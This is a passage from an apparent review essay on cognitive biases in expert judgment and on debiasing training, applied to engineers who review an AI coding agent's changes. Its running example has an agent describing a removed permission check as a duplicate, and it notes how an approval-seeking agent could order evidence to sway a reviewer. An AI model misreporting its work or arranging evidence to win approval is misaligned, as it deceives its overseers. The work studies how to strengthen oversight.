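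The order of the cases also seemed to affect philosophers' principles in the same experiment. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of those who read Switch first later endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. The doctrine holds that it is worse to harm somebody as a means than as a side effect. When two pairs of cases both favoured one answer, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. This would be worrying for an organisation that asks experts to write review standards after looking at examples. However, the effect did not appear in a second, larger experiment (59% and 62%), so it is much less certain than the effect on judgments of the cases themselves.

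Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) designed that second experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, to find conditions under which expertise does help. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Nearly all had doctorates. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor, so nobody touches him. Participants then answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one in each frame.

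Half the participants received instructions to reflect. Before starting, they were told to think of arguments for and against their first reaction and to consider how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". After each case, they had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The table gives the main results. An odds ratio of 7.9 means that the odds of choosing the gamble were 7.9 times as high in the "die" frame as in the other frame. By the usual conversion, this is a d of about 1.1.

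| What varied | Group | Judgment | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Philosophers | Chose the gamble | 79% with "die", 32% with "saved" | Odds ratio 7.9 |
| Wording | Other academics | Chose the gamble | 83% with "die", 43% with "saved" | Odds ratio 6.4 |
| Order | Everyone | Badness of Switch, from 1 to 7 | 3.2 when first, 4.2 when second | d = 0.62 |
| Order | Everyone | Badness of Drop | 4.8 when first, 4.3 when second | d = 0.31 |
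| Order | Everyone | Badness of Push | 5.5 when first, 5.2 when second | d = 0.18 |
| Order | Everyone | Rated Push and Switch the same | 24% with Switch first, 45% with Push first | Odds ratio 0.39 |
| Order | Everyone | Rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% with Switch first, 70% with Drop first | Odds ratio 0.37 |

Philosophers were no less susceptible to order and framing effects than the other academics, and the samples were large enough to detect even a small difference between the groups. The reflection instructions roughly doubled median response times on the trolley cases, from 49 to 98 seconds on the first and from 34 to 66 on the second. People who received the instructions were also less likely to rate the paired cases as equal, but the order and framing effects were as large as they were without the instructions.

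Knowing the material did not help either. Among the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of the double effect, and 62% knew about framing effects. Some claimed expertise on these topics (20% and 13%, respectively), and some said their opinions had been stable beforehand (40% and 26%). None of these groups showed smaller effects. When the order of the cases changed, the share rating them as equal went from 26% to 56% among professors who specialised in ethics, and from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. That difference could be chance, and the subgroups were too small to rule out a modest benefit of expertise. But these data give little support to the idea that a stable opinion protects people from these effects, or that people can tell whether their opinions are stable.

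Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested five biases in moral philosophers and laypeople and found a small advantage for the philosophers. Whether an action was described as saving swimmers or as killing a fisherman significantly changed only the laypeople's judgments, while the disease problem affected both groups. I would not rely much on the philosophers' advantage, because Wiegmann acknowledged that the swimmers and fisherman effect in laypeople would not be significant after correcting for testing five biases, and the overall difference between the groups was not significant either.

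### Is it a fair test?

Intuition improves when people find out whether they were right. Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and Alexander (2010), in *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?*, argued that philosophers rarely get this feedback. For example, no later event shows whether it was permissible to switch the trolley. The engineer is better placed, because some of the changes she approves will break something and she will hear about it. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, adds that skill with thought experiments involves considering a scenario in context and alongside related ones, so philosophers needn't be better than anyone else at judging isolated cases.

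The feedback reply is somewhat persuasive, but physicians also learn what happens to many of their patients, and their choices still depended on whether they saw survival or mortality figures. If a change fails, the engineer also learns only that she should have rejected it, not that she would have done so had the report given the 30 failures instead of the 970 successes. Feedback might still help indirectly by teaching her how bad a 3% failure rate is in refund software, so that she reacts to the rate rather than its description.

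Another objection is that the shifts may be reasonable. Mandel (2014) suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the sure option better in one frame than in the other. Reyna and colleagues told their participants that every number was exact, and the accountants still showed the effect. On order effects, Horne and Livengood point out in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* that someone who judges a second case differently may have learned something from the first. This is a good reason for caution about novices, but it is less convincing for ethicists who have taught both cases for years.

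### Warnings, reasons and second descriptions

The philosophers who already knew about framing effects had, in a sense, been warned, but explicit warnings have worked better in some experiments. *Debiasing the Framing Effect* (Cheng and Wu, 2010) reported that a strong warning removed the effect, while a mild one worked only for people who felt involved in the decision. However, the participants were students who were warned just before a test question, and it is hard to keep up such strong warnings through a year of reviews.

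Studies conflict on whether listing reasons reduces framing effects. *Framing Effect Debiasing in Medical Decision Making* (Almashat et al., 2008) found no framing effect among students who first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment. *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003) found that asking people to justify their choices did not reduce framing effects. The philosophers' reflection period was a similar exercise, since they were asked for arguments on both sides, but they didn't have to write them down. A likely weakness of listing reasons is that people draw them from the description in front of them, so someone who has read only about deaths can write a careful list of reasons to avoid deaths and still be influenced by the framing.

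Seeing the other description supplies what such a list may lack. In the 2015 experiment, people who had just answered a very similar problem in the opposite frame gave answers closer to an even split than people who saw the same frame first. The accountants and students also saw both frames, but one problem was about a disease and the other about a business, and their second answers showed no less framing than their first. So the engineer probably needs to see the same fact described both ways, not just some good news and some bad news in the course of a day.

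The timing of the second frame also matters. Second answers can split evenly because people repeat their first answer to stay consistent. Someone who chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 lives may choose it again when the next problem mentions deaths, in which case the first frame determined both answers. The bank should therefore show "970 correct, 30 wrong" before the engineer forms an opinion, rather than adding the second number afterwards as a check.

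Political scientists have the most evidence on competing descriptions. Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled framing experiments on political questions and found that the average effect fell to d = 0.18 when participants also saw a competing frame. Political frames often stress different considerations, such as free speech or public safety in a dispute over a rally, so the second frame may add information as well as new wording. The result is therefore encouraging for an engineer who gets two accounts of a change, but less informative about stating the same number in two ways. The participants were mostly members of the public, not experts judging their own field.

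### How order changes a belief

The order effects in philosophers concern separate cases, like those in a monitor's queue. The engineer faces a different kind when she reads several pieces of evidence about one change. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) proposed a belief-adjustment model for this second kind in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*.

Let S be how strongly she believes that the change is safe, from 0 to 1, and let s be the strength of a new piece of evidence, also from 0 to 1. In a simple form of the model, she adjusts her belief like this:

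after good news: new S = S + (1 − S) × s

after bad news: new S = S − S × s

Good news raises an expert's belief by a fraction of the gap between that belief and certainty, and bad news lowers it by a fraction of its current level. The same bad news therefore lowers her belief more when it is high. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and reads one good and one bad item, each with a strength of 0.6. If the good item comes first, she rises to 0.8 and then drops to 0.32. If the bad item comes first, she drops to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. The evidence is the same in both orders, but she ends on the side of 0.5 that the later item favors. Psychologists call this recency, and the opposite pattern, in which early items count for more, primacy.

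The gap between the two orders equals the strength of the good item multiplied by the strength of the bad one, whatever her starting belief. In this case it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Two weak items of 0.1 would produce a gap of only 0.01. The model also predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, each independent item multiplies the odds, so their order doesn't affect the result. The gap is therefore a bias by that standard, unless the order itself carries information. For instance, a test result from after the agent's last edit deserves more weight than one from before it.

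The report contains four reassuring test results and one note on a missing permission check. If each test result has a strength of 0.3, the note has a strength of 0.6, and the engineer's confidence again starts at 0.5, the model predicts that her confidence ends at 0.35 with the note last and 0.81 with the note first. Under this model, an agent that wanted approval would do better to mention the problem first and follow it with the good news, which is the reverse of the usual advice to bury problems at the end.

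This holds only if she updates her belief after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy when people read a short, simple series and judge once at the end, because they form a view from the first items and adjust it for the rest. With complex material, they expected recency even when people judge only at the end, because people can't hold everything in mind and so update as they go. In long series, attention fades and the early items gain weight. A note on the last page has no effect if the engineer runs out of time before reaching it. Nobody can tell which position is most harmful without knowing how a reviewer works through a report.

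### Auditors, accountability and judging at the end

Auditors are good subjects for testing the model because they revise their opinion of a company as documents come in. *Sequential Belief Revision in Auditing* (Ashton and Ashton, 1988) and *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, 1990) both found that later evidence had more influence (a recency effect) when auditors updated their opinions step by step on mixed evidence. When the evidence all pointed in one direction, Tubbs and colleagues found no order effect, as the model predicts.

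Asking for a single judgment at the end weakened recency in some audit tasks but not in others, which fits the prediction that people update as they go when the material is complex, as a 900-line change is. If the bank's software withheld the approval form until the engineer had opened every item, it would stop her from committing herself halfway, but not from forming an opinion. Trotman and Wright (1996), in *Recency Effects*, found that experience with the specific audit task reduced the bias. Such experience differs from general seniority, much as knowing what sentence to give differs from knowing criminal law.

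Accountability, the expectation of having to justify a judgment to somebody, has reduced order effects more reliably than framing effects. Tetlock (1983), in *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, gave people evidence from a murder case in different orders. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave more weight to what they read first, while those who knew in advance that they would have to justify it did not. Telling people only after they had read the evidence did not help, presumably because their first impression had already affected how they took it in.

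Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, asked executive MBA students and practising auditors to judge whether a company was likely to survive. Accountability reduced recency among the students. The auditors showed little recency even without it, perhaps because audit firms routinely review their work, so the experiment offers limited evidence that accountability corrects biased experts. Cushing and Ahlawat (1996), in *Mitigation of Recency Bias in Audit Judgment*, found recency in auditors, but not in those who had to document their reasoning. Writing a justification adds little work to a software review, and many companies already require one.

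Kennedy proposed that accountability makes people try harder, so it should correct biases caused by too little effort but not those caused by missing or misleading information. Her later study, *Debiasing the Curse of Knowledge in Audit Judgment* (1995), found that accountability did not stop people who knew the outcome of a case from overestimating how predictable it was. The distinction could also explain why longer reflection failed with the philosophers. An engineer who tries harder can reread the first test result and weigh it again, but effort alone doesn't bring to mind a description she has never seen.

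Accountability can also make judgments worse. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) concluded that it improves thinking mainly when people learn of it beforehand, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect questions about how they reached the judgment. When people know the audience's view, they tend to move toward it. If the engineer answers to a manager who has promised the refund feature by Friday, she may become more lenient, and her written justification will only make the leniency look carefully reasoned. She should answer to somebody who has no stake in the release and who asks what she checked.

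### What the reviewer has to know

Only some remedies require the engineer to realise that the evidence could have been worded or ordered differently. This difference matters because she normally sees only one version of the report.

| Remedy | Must she know that another frame or order exists? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Yes | She must work out how the other version would have affected her |
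| Imagining other descriptions | Yes | She must produce them herself |
| Converting a figure, such as 970 correct into 30 wrong | Yes | The report must give the total |
| Listing reasons for and against | No | Reasons that don't all come from the report's own wording |
| Seeing both descriptions together | No | Somebody else must write the second one |
| One judgment at the end | No | Evidence simple enough to hold in mind |
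| Accountability or written justification | No | Advance notice, and an audience whose preference she doesn't know |
| Randomized order | No | Software that can separate the report into items |

The bank can automate the second description for numbers. A few lines of code could print the failure count next to every success count, and the engineer would need no training to benefit. Verbal descriptions are harder. The agent wrote in its note that it had removed a duplicate check, and it could have written just as briefly that it had removed a permission check. Unlike a failure count, the second description can't be calculated from the first. Somebody has to read the code to find out that the second description is available, and whether the first one is true.

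## Does debiasing training last and carry over to new tasks?

Most debiasing experiments tested people right after the training, on the same kind of problem, so they can't show whether the benefit lasts or carries over to new tasks. If the bank sends the engineer on a debiasing course in March, the course is worth the money only if she judges refund code better in June, without a reminder about anchoring.

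*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials of debiasing courses for students, with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies that measured how likely people were to make biased judgments, training reduced bias by an average of g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). With an effect of that size, if half of an untrained class fell for a trick question, roughly 40% of a trained class would.

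That would justify an afternoon's course, but the true effect may be smaller. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning the reviewers either found flaws that could have distorted its result or couldn't rule them out. The reviewers also found some signs that failed trials had gone unpublished. They concluded that courses can reduce bias on the tasks they target, but left open whether students decide better outside the classroom.

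Practice with feedback worked better than lessons that only explained what a bias is, according to *Change my mind* (2025), a University of Queensland press release about the review. Overconfidence was relatively easy to reduce, perhaps because people rarely hear how often they are wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs, "proved almost impossible to budge", according to *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post by two of the reviewers.

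### A detective game and a video

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a single training session could have a lasting effect. A research agency of the US intelligence community funded the work and chose six biases it considered important for analysts. In two experiments, each covering three of the biases, the researchers randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour.

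In the videos, a narrator defined the biases, actors committed them, and the narrator suggested remedies such as considering other explanations or other anchors. The games taught similar remedies but made players commit the biases first. In one game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions on limited evidence. At the end of each level, experts explained the biases, and players saw how biased their own decisions had been. They then solved practice problems and learned immediately whether they got them right. In the game that covered anchoring, players who gave biased answers got extra problems, up to 16 in all.

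The table shows how much people's scores improved from a pre-training test, as Cohen's d. The follow-up came after 8 weeks for the first three biases and after 12 weeks for the others.

| Bias | What it means | Game, right after | Game, follow-up | Video, right after | Video, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | Thinking oneself less biased than one's peers | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
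| Fundamental attribution error | Explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | Favouring evidence for what one already believes | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | Staying too close to a number seen earlier | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Social projection | Assuming that others think and feel as one does | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
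| Representativeness | Judging probability by resemblance | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

Most of these effects are at least twice the 0.26 in the meta-analysis, but the two aren't directly comparable. The meta-analysis compared trained people with untrained people. Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, so they compared people with their own earlier scores, and some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which even people who had watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who had played the games.

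The games generally worked better than the video, but the two reduced anchoring about equally. If personal feedback and extra practice gave the games their advantage, they added no benefit for anchoring. The anchoring test had a reliability of only 0.52 to 0.62, but a test too unreliable to rank individuals can still detect an average improvement. Korteling and colleagues therefore go too far in wanting to discard the result altogether.

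The missing control group is a more serious problem, which a later experiment partly addressed. *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2020) included people who only took the tests, with a five-minute break between them. Watching somebody else play the game reduced the three biases it covered, including anchoring, and improved judgment more than taking the tests did. But the second test came immediately after the training, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. In another experiment in Korteling's review, by Lee and colleagues, neither a game nor a slideshow reduced anchoring on its own, but the two together did, and the benefit remained after four weeks. So training can probably reduce anchoring for some weeks, though researchers know little about which part of it produces the effect.

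The videos were better than the games at teaching people to recognise the biases and tell them apart. In the first experiment, scores on a test of that knowledge rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 after the video and from 36 to 59 after the game, but the game players were less biased. A bank that compared courses by quizzing staff on definitions could easily pick the one that reduces bias less.

Yoon and colleagues also taught people, in a few minutes, to average their own estimate with an adviser's. An engineer who followed that rule would average her 15% estimate with the agent's 2% and answer 8.5%, whereas an engineer trained about anchoring would be wary of moving toward the 2% at all. Which training helps her more depends on the agent's track record.

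### Training by analogy

People often fail to use a lesson because a new problem doesn't look like the one they practised on. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, tried to overcome this by having people compare stories. Small groups read several stories that looked different but contained the same bias, and tried to work out what the stories had in common. The trainer then explained the bias, and participants recalled times they had committed it, learned ways to avoid it and planned how to use them.

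The researchers gave 100 Hungarian students three hours of training on ten biases. Each student learned some of the biases by analogy and the rest from a presentation, and another 54 students had no training. Four weeks later, students who had learned the statistical biases by analogy, such as trusting a small sample too much, did better on them than the untrained students, but not significantly better than students who had learned them from a presentation. The researchers detected no improvement in the other biases, which included anchoring, framing, overconfidence, the sunk cost fallacy (continuing because of what one has already spent) and outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out).

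The test was weak because most biases had only one multiple-choice question, with 30 to 60 seconds to answer it. On the anchoring question, 64% of students answered correctly before the training. So Aczel and colleagues could easily have missed a modest benefit. Their explanation for the pattern is still worth taking seriously. Somebody who trusts a small sample may lack knowledge that a course can supply. With most of the other biases, people may know what they ought to do but fail to do it.

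### A test that nobody announced

Daniel Kahneman made a similar objection to debiasing training in general. In a 2018 interview quoted in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, he said that training might teach people to reason when something prompts them, but "the world doesn't provide cues". A bias test provides many cues. For example, someone who has just taken a course on anchoring can guess what the researcher wants when a question contains a suspicious number.

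Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed the cues. Graduate business students at HEC Paris signed up for a session with the detective game, which their school advertised as a way to improve managerial decisions. In one of their ordinary classes, a different teacher gave them a business case to solve. Nobody told them the two were connected, and only some of them had played the game by then.

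In the case, each student leads a motor-racing team and has to decide whether to race or withdraw. The prize money is a reason to race, but the engine has failed before, and the day is cold. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine failed, and it looks inconclusive by itself. Another shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. A student who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in this cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

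Among the 290 students who didn't already know the case, 72.2% of untrained students chose to race, compared with 58.8% of trained students. The accepted manuscript and the first typeset version of the study give the relative reduction as 29%. The abstract on the journal's website now gives 19%, which is correct because the difference of 13.4 percentage points is 19% of 72.2. The school had to train seven or eight students to change one decision, and most trained students still got the case wrong.

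Students chose their own sessions, so the trained group might have been better at such cases to begin with. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for grades and scores on a short reasoning test. It also appeared among the 94 students who played the game within three days before or after the case. In that group, 48.0% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 72.7% of the untrained. These checks make selection an unlikely explanation for the whole effect, though random assignment would have been better.

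The evidence on how long the effect lasted is weaker. Among students who had trained at least six weeks earlier, 63.2% raced, which is not significantly different from the 56.8% among those who had trained within 11 days. But the six-week group had only 57 students, and the difference between them and the untrained students could also be due to chance.

The case also had only one right answer, the cautious one. A course that made people more cautious about everything would have produced the same result, just as an engineer who rejects more changes of every kind catches more bad ones. The trained students were indeed less confident. They gave fewer arguments for racing than the untrained students but not significantly more against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature, the decisive fact. But Sellier and colleagues found that confidence did not explain the effect of training. A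 second case in which racing was the right choice would have made the test more convincing.

This was the only study of transfer that Korteling and colleagues included in their review. They looked for experiments that tested people at least two weeks after training, or that measured realistic behaviour outside the training setting. Only 12 of the 52 studies they screened met their standards. All 12 measured retention, none for longer than 12 weeks, and 11 tested games or videos on much the same few biases. Most of the games still had an effect at the later test, and playing twice usually helped more than playing once. The reviewers concluded that there is not yet enough evidence that such training substantially improves real decisions.

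The review was too harsh on the transfer study. It took the 19% to mean that training had carried over for 19% of the students, but nobody worked on the case both before and after training, so the experiment can't show how many people changed. The review's overall verdict is still reasonable, and there is even less evidence for the biases in the engineer's report. The 12 studies covered 14 biases, but only one study, on training by analogy, included framing, and it found no benefit. None included order effects.

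Korteling and colleagues also suspect that trainees learn a trick. The game teaches people to look for evidence that would disprove a hypothesis, which is useful but addresses only one part of confirmation bias. This might explain why the game reduced confirmation bias while the meta-analysis found the bias hard to reduce. However, the game also reduced kinds of confirmation bias that it never taught, and this benefit was still clear after eight weeks (d = 0.65). Even one good trick may help an engineer, provided that she recognises when to use it.

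### What worked for doctors

Medical schools have tried to teach this kind of recognition through cognitive forcing strategies, in which a doctor learns to notice when a situation invites a particular bias and then deliberately checks for it. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, taught such strategies to 145 final-year medical students in a 90-minute seminar with practice cases and feedback. Another 46 students spent the time on private study. The study covered two biases. One was stopping the search after finding a first diagnosis, as when a doctor sees a broken bone on an X-ray and misses a dislocated finger on the same image.

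About three weeks later, the students took an exam that included cases with two correct diagnoses. On these cases, 52% of trained students and 48% of untrained students looked for a second diagnosis, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On cases with no second diagnosis to find, 64% of trained and 77% of untrained students named one anyway. In signal detection terms, neither group had any sensitivity on this task, and telling students to search harder couldn't help them tell the two kinds of case apart.

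The researchers did not assign students at random, and they had too few untrained students to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 20 percentage points. They suggest that experienced doctors might benefit more than students, because doctors rely more on the quick recognition that these strategies are meant to check. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors diagnosed bipolar disorder in children more accurately, on written cases designed to provoke those errors. But Norman, who also worked on the Sherbino trial, concluded in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016) that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits.

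Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tested the knowledge approach in a randomized experiment with 91 trainee doctors at eight Brazilian hospitals. Availability bias here means giving a patient the diagnosis that comes most easily to mind, for instance because the doctor has just seen a similar case. (The "immunising" has nothing to do with inoculation against persuasion, which uses weakened arguments.)

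The training took two hours. For each written case, the doctors gave a diagnosis and listed the findings that supported it, those that counted against it and those they would have expected but did not see. They did the same for the alternative diagnoses, then picked out the features that best distinguished the diagnoses. Finally, they compared their answers with tables that four experts had filled in and marked what they had missed. Half the doctors worked on diseases that cause jaundice and half on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea.

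A week later, in what looked like a separate study, the researchers showed all the doctors a case of either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease. The doctors then diagnosed new patients, some of whom had symptoms similar to that case but a different disease. On these similar patients, doctors who had practised on the relevant diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, and doctors who had practised on the other diseases scored 0.24. The two groups did not differ significantly on patients who did not resemble the earlier case.

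Doctors in this experiment's comparison group did the same two-hour exercise, listing evidence against their first answers and comparing alternatives, but for other diseases. If the exercise had taught them a general habit of doubting their first idea, it should have protected them a week later, but they were still misled. Knowing how particular diseases differ protected the other doctors.

A bank could copy the method by having the engineer compare real examples of harmless cleanup and removed permission checks, and learn which details distinguish them, such as whether another part of the program still makes the check. Based on the experiment, this should help with permission checks but might not help with errors in currency conversion. It is also uncertain how much a senior engineer would gain. The doctors were trainees, the benefit was tested over only a week, and the researchers expect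 that experienced physicians would already have more of the relevant knowledge.

### Analysts and forecasters

Intelligence agencies teach a general procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence in a table, then check each piece of evidence against every explanation. They are supposed to pay particular attention to evidence that doesn't fit, so the method resembles consider-the-opposite but involves more written work.

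Analysis of competing hypotheses has done poorly in tests. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) had two groups of analysts estimate probabilities. One group had recently learned the method and used it, while the other had neither learned it nor been told to use it. The trained analysts' probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate. Whitesmith (2019) found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. One possible reason is that assessing evidence item by item discourages analysts from noticing that several items come from the same source. Four reassuring test results would fill four rows of the engineer's table, even if they all came from one test script that the agent wrote. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses"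 in intelligence analysis*, point out that agencies rely on such techniques to prevent bias, although there is little evidence on how they are applied or whether they work.

Training did better in forecasting tournaments, where volunteers estimate the probability of world events and the organisers later score them against what happened. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) tested a course that took less than an hour and covered topics such as how often similar events had happened before. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't:

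Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast of 0.7 for something that then happens scores 0.09, and lower scores are better. Over four years of tournaments, forecasters who took the course scored 6% to 11% better than those who didn't. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, trained ones would average about 0.18 or 0.19. The gain is small, but it is in accuracy, which most bias tests don't measure.

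### Can overseers get the feedback?

The more successful courses tended to combine practice with feedback. The game players and the Brazilian doctors worked on specific problems and saw their own mistakes within minutes or hours, and forecasters eventually learn how every question turned out. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the anchoring video worked as well as the game and Sherbino's students had feedback during their seminar. But lessons that only describe biases have the weakest record, and the knowledge that did help was specific and checkable.

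In medicine, computers can now provide such practice on a large scale. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* (2026) followed 1,066 students at five North American medical schools through 12,400 simulated cases with automatic scoring. With repeated practice, they justified their diagnoses better, ordered better tests and made fewer misdiagnoses. The study was observational, so the students' other classes may explain some of the improvement. Practising doctors get less feedback, and the review *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) notes that they have few incentives to use systematic feedback on their diagnoses, even though experts have called for it.

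Overseers get slow, one-sided feedback from their ordinary work. In the earlier example of 2,000 changes, the reviewer approves 8 of the 20 bad ones and may hear about some of them months later, when refunds go missing. She also rejects 396 good changes, and she never finds out that they were fine unless somebody argues with her. Nearly all her feedback is therefore about being too lenient. She could learn from it to reject more changes, but she would learn little about which ones to reject.

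A red-teamer's task is easier in one respect, because she knows within seconds when an attack has worked. But when an attack fails, she can't tell whether the system is safe or she tried the wrong attack.

The bank could fill the gaps by mixing old changes with known outcomes into the queue and telling the reviewer the answer as soon as she decides. It would need to include good changes as well as bad ones, or it would train her to be stricter, as her ordinary work does. It would also need new examples whenever it switched to a new AI agent, because knowing one agent's typical mistakes may not help her much in catching another's.

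This kind of training depends on somebody knowing the right answers. Four specialists could fill in the tables for the Brazilian doctors, but nobody can do the same for AI work that people can't reliably check. Overseers could practise on work that is easy to check and hope that the skill carries over, but the evidence from weather forecasters is discouraging. They get clear feedback every day, and as Morewedge and colleagues point out, their rain forecasts are well calibrated, so it rains on about 70% of the days when they put the chance at 70%. But when researchers asked them general knowledge questions, they were overconfident.

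## Do trained professionals still accept wrong answers from an AI?

A bank that wanted its reviewers to handle AI better might teach them about AI itself instead of about anchoring, covering what language models do well, how they fail and how to check their answers. This training is meant to reduce automation bias, so that reviewers check answers properly before accepting them. Most of the useful experiments tested doctors, because researchers can take a medical case with a known diagnosis and have an AI suggest the wrong one.

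### How people come to accept a wrong answer

If the engineer had found the deleted permission check herself, she would have wondered why it was there and searched the program for an explanation. Because the agent's note already explains the check as a duplicate, she has less reason to search. She opens the one file mentioned in the note and finds another check with a similar name. That check controls who can log in, not who can issue refunds, but she accepts it because she was looking for a second check. She feels she has confirmed the note herself, although she would have found the same file even if the note were false.

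The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude toward AI.

Following a wrong answer is called an error of commission, while missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it is an error of omission. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But it suggests that a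 report that doesn't mention the deleted check could mislead the engineer as badly as a false explanation of it.

Some of this has little to do with AI. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether they believed the same incorrect advice came from an AI or a human expert.

### When it is reasonable to rely on an AI

Suppose the engineer would judge 850 of 1,000 changes correctly on her own, while the agent judges 950 correctly. If she adopts all of the agent's verdicts, she makes 50 mistakes instead of 150. All 50 are wrong answers she accepted from the agent, even though following it cut her errors by two thirds. Accepting a wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself. The evidence is stronger if she skipped a quick check on a dangerous change or overlooked something in plain view that contradicted the agent.

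However, if she always agrees, the bank could get the same results without her. Her review is useful only if she catches some of the agent's 50 mistakes without overruling too many of its 950 correct verdicts. That takes sensitivity, which she won't gain just by becoming more suspicious in general.

For numerical estimates, researchers measure reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

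If the engineer writes down 15%, sees the agent's 2% and changes her answer to 6%, the weight she gives the agent's advice is (6 − 15) / (2 − 15), or about 0.69. It would be 0 if she ignored the agent and 1 if she adopted its figure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, and that people usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Her 0.69 could still be right if the agent estimates risks much better than she does. But advice from an agent whose training rewarded approval may not be well intentioned.

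Relying too little on an AI can also lead to worse judgments. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for a set of difficult cases. Sánchez reports that the median reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test either explanation. Training those physicians only to distrust the model could have made their reasoning worse.

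### Forty-four physicians with 20 hours of training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with ordinary medical resources.

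The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the AI's recommendations unmodified and another 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

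Three physicians graded the responses without knowing which group each came from. The researchers' scoring plan, published beforehand as *Trust or Verify?* (2025) in the AEA RCT Registry, gave points for up to three plausible diagnoses, findings for and against each, the final choice and sensible next steps. A participating physician who copied a wrong diagnosis could therefore still earn some points by listing good alternatives.

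| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
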